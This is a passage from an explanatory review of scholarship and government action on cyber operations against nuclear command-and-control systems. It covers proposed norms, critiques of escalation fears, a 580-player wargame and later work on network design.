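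Of the nine proposals, the one closest to Acton's pledge would protect C3I satellites from other satellites. Each country would promise to keep its satellites at least 700 kilometres from those the others had declared in certain high orbits. A satellite could enter one of these keep-out zones while repositioning, but only with 24 hours' notice, and it would have to stay at least 250 kilometres from the declared satellite. A fuel-efficient approach from the edge of the zone to the centre would take about a day, which would give the target time to move. The three governments could check compliance by tracking satellites with their own sensors. Outsiders can't track malware this way, which may be why the list doesn't include Acton's pledge.

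Both of Acton's norms appear in similar forms in the paper by Levite and colleagues, which came out of a dialogue between the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. The dialogue began in 2017, before Acton's essay, and the paper cites other work by him. Chinese participants generally welcomed a promise to stay out of core nuclear C3I systems, and thought it would reduce the pressure on China to enlarge its arsenal and put its forces on higher alert. American experts found the idea inadvisable or impractical. They assumed that China would start any conflict, didn't want to give up cyber tools that could limit China's ability to escalate, and doubted that China would keep such a promise. They preferred classified risk assessments and tabletop exercises within the US government, which resemble Acton's internal review.

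The paper records no similar disagreement over high-level authorisation. But the detailed version of that proposal covers only decisions to attack nuclear weapons and C3I systems during a conflict, so an agency could still approve espionage by itself.

American and Russian experts went further in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023), after meeting unofficially online in 2020 and 2021. They proposed that the two countries refrain from interfering with each other's nuclear weapons and C3I systems, and explicitly included intrusions to gather intelligence. They argued that neither country would lose much, because the information gained would probably not be decisive. They also wanted any cyber operation that could disrupt another country's nuclear deterrent to need approval at the same level as nuclear use. Like Acton, whose 2018 article on entanglement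 the report cites, they accepted that reliable verification might be impossible.

More recent authors have mostly looked for agreements that governments might accept more easily. Iore (2025), in *Attacking the Brain*, would prefer a treaty protecting nuclear C3I systems from cyber and physical attack, but thinks distrust makes a binding one impossible for now. In a December 2025 paper for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Simon Cleobury and Maÿlis Mennesson suggest a political commitment not to target the satellites in these systems. They expect Beijing to object that this commitment would favour the United States, which has the most to protect. Crawford (2026), in *The Need for an International Law-Informed Code of Conduct*, proposes 15 non-binding rules for running nuclear C3I systems.

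In *"Hacking" Away at Risks Arising at the Cyber-Nuclear Nexus*, Thies suggests that the United States and Russia start by comparing how each assesses the risks of its own cyber operations. Each country would then at least hear about the other's version of the internal review that Acton proposed.

### What governments have done

Governments have been more willing to protect their own systems than to promise not to interfere with those of other countries. The American defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2022 required a "fail-safe" review of nuclear weapons, command and control, and warning systems. The Nuclear Threat Initiative had campaigned for the review with cyber threats in mind. According to RSIS, the United States is projected to spend $154 billion on modernising its nuclear C3I systems between 2025 and 2034.

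On the norms, Cleobury and Mennesson wrote in December 2025 that the three major nuclear powers were not discussing these systems. In March 2026 Crawford found that no existing treaty specifically mentions them, and thought a new one unlikely. Leaders could have exchanged assurances privately, but a secret assurance would do little to establish a norm. The nearest public commitment is a November 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but it does not limit hacking of the systems that inform those decisions.

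## How was the essay received, and what does later evidence show?

Scholars who cite the essay mostly focus on the worry that a government might overreact if it found an intruder in its nuclear networks during a crisis. Some share this worry, and others think it is exaggerated. Direct evidence is scarce because governments keep their nuclear networks and their hacking secret, so later work has relied on official documents, reasoning from other kinds of cyber conflict, and a large wargame.

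### American and Chinese views of the danger

Within months, Buchanan and Cunningham (2020) cited Acton's essay in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* as an example of the worry that cyber operations could cause inadvertent escalation. They asked whether the discovery of an intruder could turn a political crisis between the United States and China into armed conflict, whereas Acton asked how a conventional war might become nuclear.

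They write about what the American military calls operational preparation of the environment, the groundwork inside a target's network that most serious cyberattacks require. Like Acton, they stress that this groundwork is hard to distinguish from espionage, and they note some evidence that the hackers who blacked out part of Ukraine in 2015 had originally broken in to spy.

A government that finds such an intruder might use force because it fears an imminent cyberattack, or hold back because it thinks the attack would do little harm or because it expects to lose a war. The reason matters for predicting what it would do next time. Buchanan and Cunningham argue that in a crisis during the 2010s, China's much weaker conventional forces would have given it a strong incentive to hold back, however threatening it found an American intrusion, though this incentive is fading.

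Buchanan and Cunningham found American officials who understood the problem. A 2012 directive signed by Barack Obama, which Edward Snowden leaked the following year, required presidential approval for any cyber operation reasonably likely to have "significant consequences", including a serious response against the United States. Because it covered spying as well as attacks, it closely resembled the internal review that Acton later recommended. In 2018 Donald Trump signed a memorandum, still classified when they wrote, that gave military commanders more freedom. So American practice had moved away from Acton's advice shortly before he published it, at least for cyber operations in general.

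The Chinese sources are older and scarcer. In the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, strategists at the Chinese military's main research academy wrote that cyber surveillance and cyberattack work on "essentially identical" principles, and that an operator can turn one into the other by pressing a key. But they also thought cyber reconnaissance was unlikely to trigger a crisis or a war, and didn't reconcile the two claims. Buchanan and Cunningham found no sign that the Chinese military had procedures for managing the risk. Liu Yangyue, a Chinese scholar they cite, doubts that governments assume the worst when someone hacks them. But Liu worries about a third party's intrusion coming to light during a military operation, and gives the same 1998 example as Acton.

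Communication between Washington and Beijing was also poor. They had only a hotline for cybercrime and a general defence hotline, whereas Washington and Moscow had a direct line for cyber incidents. In a crisis, the people on the defence hotline would probably be national security generalists who might not know how routine some intrusions are.

Buchanan and Cunningham conclude only that the risk of inadvertent escalation "cannot be dismissed". They chose a Sino-American crisis because the danger should be easiest to find there, but they acknowledge that their evidence neither clearly confirms the danger nor shows it to be a myth. Little of the evidence concerns nuclear networks specifically. It does support Acton's premise that spying and preparing an attack look alike, which strategists in both countries recognised.

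### The case for expecting restraint

Erica Lonergan and Keren Yarhi-Milo, in War on the Rocks in 2022, name Acton among the scholars who fear that a misread intrusion could create pressure to use nuclear weapons. They think this fear may be misplaced. Besides their points about secrecy, timing and damage, they argue that breaking into a nuclear system is harder than people assume. The attacker has to get in, build a tool for that particular system and keep its access hidden until the right moment, and the attack may still achieve less than the attacker hoped.

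Acton's essay predates these objections, so any answer drawn from it is an inference, not his reply. The essay partly answers the objection about difficulty, because the fear of damage limitation that Acton describes doesn't depend on whether the hacking would work. But difficulty does weaken his argument about espionage, spreading malware and third-party intrusions, because fewer successful intrusions mean fewer chances for someone to misread one. He doesn't estimate how many successful intrusions there are.

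Secrecy makes a real intrusion less likely to be discovered, but it also contributes to the false positives Acton describes. Buchanan and Cunningham explain the timing better than the essay does. An attacker must start preparing months or years ahead, so the code is already in place when a crisis begins, which is when they expect defenders to look hardest.

As for damage, Lonergan and Yarhi-Milo point out that the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid disrupted service for only a few hours. Acton would presumably accept the comparison, since he expects a cyberattack on nuclear C3I systems to be a "pause button" at best. But an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, so a government that fears a disarming strike would consider a few hours without the ability to launch a very long time.

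Lonergan and Yarhi-Milo worry more about cyber operations that a government wants its enemy to see. They feared that American officials might hack a Russian nuclear system during the war in Ukraine to show resolve, perhaps because it seemed safer than moving troops. They think civilian leaders find such signals more attractive than military officers do and often know less about the technical details. To be credible, the operation would have to be visible and show that it could have a meaningful effect. Russia could then mistake it for a real attack and disperse its forces, ready its warheads or predelegate authority to use them.

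Acton describes much the same dangerous steps, so the disagreement is mainly about how often a hidden operation would be discovered and how much alarm it would cause.

Lonergan also addressed the wider question in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023), written with Shawn Lonergan. They argue that cyberattacks with strategic effects are difficult, unreliable and limited in the harm they do, while secrecy and deniability give leaders time to calm down. An attacker may also lose a valuable source of intelligence. That risk makes attacks less likely, but it gives a government a reason to keep spying, which Acton thinks can be dangerous by itself. The Lonergans accept that cyber operations could cause inadvertent escalation under "a narrow set of conditions", which they trace to links between the conventional and nuclear domains, and this exception covers much of Acton's subject.

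The general record of restraint may also be a poor guide to a severe crisis. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, accept that hacking can relieve pressure in calmer times because it is covert, temporary and non-lethal. But they argue that when war already seems likely, governments have more reason to use cyber weapons early, since these are thought to work best by surprise, and less reason to tolerate an enemy's use of them.

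### A wargame with 580 players

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, tried to make up for the lack of real cases by running a wargame. They list Acton's essay in their references and use his definition of strategic stability as "the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first". Over about two years, 580 people played in 115 teams, in places including the US Naval War College, Stanford, Norway and Argentina.

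Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear-armed state. In the first scenario, an equally powerful neighbour stirred up an uprising in a disputed region, declared the region its own and threatened to defend it by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second, the neighbour invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and was considering using them first.

The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions. Some teams had an exploit, a way into the enemy's nuclear C3I systems that would probably stop the enemy from launching for an unknown length of time. Some had a vulnerability, meaning the enemy could do the same to them, according to intelligence reports. Others had both or neither.

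| Team's condition | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario | Used its exploit, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% | 82% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% | 92% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% | Had none |
| Neither | 28% | 0% | Had none |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9 per cent did, and all of them held an exploit. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had fewer than 30 teams, so the 21 per cent is about six teams and the 11 per cent about three. The difference between those two groups could easily be due to chance. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the difference between teams with and without an exploit.

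Teams with only a cyber vulnerability were the least likely to put their forces on nuclear alert in the second scenario, when 81 per cent of all teams did so. If fear of being disarmed pushes leaders towards nuclear weapons, these teams should have been the most dangerous. Among their players, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second thought the vulnerability led to more nuclear restraint. Some doubted that their weapons would work. No team's written plan gave fear of a cyber vulnerability as a reason to use nuclear weapons.

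This is the best evidence so far against the first of Acton's routes, fear of damage limitation. The researchers had designed the game to favour finding such an effect, by describing a cyber weapon far more powerful than they thought likely in reality. But a cabinet that thinks it may be unable to launch anything has little to gain from trying. A government that thinks some of its missiles are at risk but could still fire the rest might behave differently, and that is closer to the situation Acton expects.

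The evidence gave more support to Acton's concern about predelegation. Some vulnerable teams wanted to hand launch authority to lower-level commanders or to automate retaliation. One planned to have commanders respond with nuclear weapons to either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its C3I systems, and to tell the enemy so. Under that plan, an officer who mistook a malfunction for a cyberattack could start a nuclear war while following orders.

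Schneider and colleagues were more worried by what teams did with an exploit. In the first scenario, 45 per cent of the exploit-only teams used it, and by the second scenario, most teams with an exploit did. Just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit still included one in their second plan. In the second scenario, 43 teams explicitly described trying to disable the enemy's nuclear forces, and all but four of them included a cyberattack on the enemy's C3I systems. Many players said they chose the exploit because it seemed less escalatory than the alternatives, often because it was covert. This fits Acton's claim that officials are more willing to approve operations they expect to keep secret.

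The same results count against Acton's idea that fear of retaliation in kind could enforce a pledge against hacking nuclear networks. In the first scenario, teams that were vulnerable themselves used their exploit about half as often as teams that weren't. In the second, 92 per cent of the vulnerable teams used it. Fear of retaliation in kind seemed to deter some teams until the crisis became severe.

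The game doesn't test the three routes that Acton considers new. Players learned from a handout that the enemy had a way in and what it could do, so they didn't have to work out whether code in a network was there to spy, whether it had spread by accident, or who had put it there.

The teams also had no live opponent to respond to their plans, and each wrote only one plan per scenario. The researchers chose this design to compare results across games, and they point out that many players wrote conditional plans ("if they do this, we do that"). But inadvertent escalation happens when one government misreads another's move and the other then misreads the response, as in the invented Baltic example. The games couldn't produce that exchange because each team moved only once and no other team reacted.

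The two states in the game were also equally strong, whereas Acton worries mainly about China and Russia fearing that a stronger United States could disarm them. Since 71 per cent of the players were American, the game is weak evidence about how Chinese or Russian leaders would react.

### Does entanglement matter as much as Acton thinks?

Kroenig and Massa (2021) dispute the older argument on which the essay builds, that mixing nuclear and conventional systems makes inadvertent nuclear war more likely. Their Atlantic Council paper, *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, criticizes Acton's 2018 article, among many other works, for being vague about why a leader would ever choose to launch. They call "use it or lose it" a false dilemma, because leaders with vulnerable weapons almost always have other options.

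They also argue that history offers no support. In their account of the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War and the rivalry between India and Pakistan, nuclear-armed states used dual-capable systems or threatened their enemies' systems for decades without causing nuclear escalation. They think the United States should keep targeting such systems, which is nearly the opposite of the restraint Acton recommends.

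The historical argument weakens the 2020 essay less than it first appears to. Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991, and neither of the other cases included a large conventional war between nuclear-armed states, let alone one with hackers in their command networks. Acton also allows for more than two choices, since he expects a state to make threats or disperse its missiles before any nuclear use, and escalation through misinterpreted warning doesn't require a state to fear losing its weapons. Still, Kroenig and Massa are right that there is a gap, because Acton explains in detail how a government could come to believe that its nuclear systems were under attack but says much less about why it would then prefer nuclear use to the alternatives.

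In a report for a US military research project on deterrence, Peczeli and Bahney (2021) concluded that the main source of instability was command systems with both nuclear and conventional roles, rather than dual-capable weapons or the basing of nuclear and conventional forces together. This agrees with Acton's work on where the danger lies, and suggests that evidence about bombers and missiles may not settle the question for C3I systems.

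Jacquelyn Schneider, who led the wargame study, returned to the subject in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026). Schneider cites Acton's 2018 article and the 2020 essay for the view that entanglement can lead to inadvertent nuclear war, and complains that far too much of the literature relies on "unfounded hypotheses" about what hackers can do and how leaders would respond. The citation leaves out the essay's main addition, which was that cyber operations can cause trouble even in networks that aren't entangled.

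Schneider thinks the risk depends on how a network is built. An attacker can cripple a network that relies on a few large hubs by disabling one of them, while a network spread over many small sites with several links between them can lose some and keep working. Schneider expects the risk of inadvertent nuclear use to be highest where central hubs also serve conventional forces, because that makes them attractive targets in a conventional war. Where the hubs serve only nuclear forces, an attacker can be surer of what it is hitting, which raises the risk that it will deliberately attack first. Spreading out a shared network makes it more resilient but also more complicated, and so more prone to accidents. A network that is both spread out and purely nuclear would withstand cyberattack best, but would be the least efficient and most expensive.

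If this is right, separating nuclear from conventional networks could make matters worse unless governments also spread out the nuclear ones. Schneider is not very worried about attacks on individual sensors, because modern militaries have so many, and is more concerned about attacks on the centres that combine their data. This view of sensors may be too optimistic for American missile warning, which by Acton's 2018 count would soon depend on very few satellites.

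Schneider worries most about cyberattacks that corrupt data without shutting anything down. Operators who discovered a small amount of false information might stop trusting anything on their screens, and if their forces were already on alert, the confusion could lead to accidental nuclear use. Acton had warned that hackers might deceive leaders; Schneider argues that discovering the deception is dangerous too. Schneider applies a theory to public information about real networks, with no new test of how people would behave. Schneider does note, reassuringly, that people have so far tended to be "overly cautious" about nuclear false alarms, especially those caused by cyber vulnerabilities.
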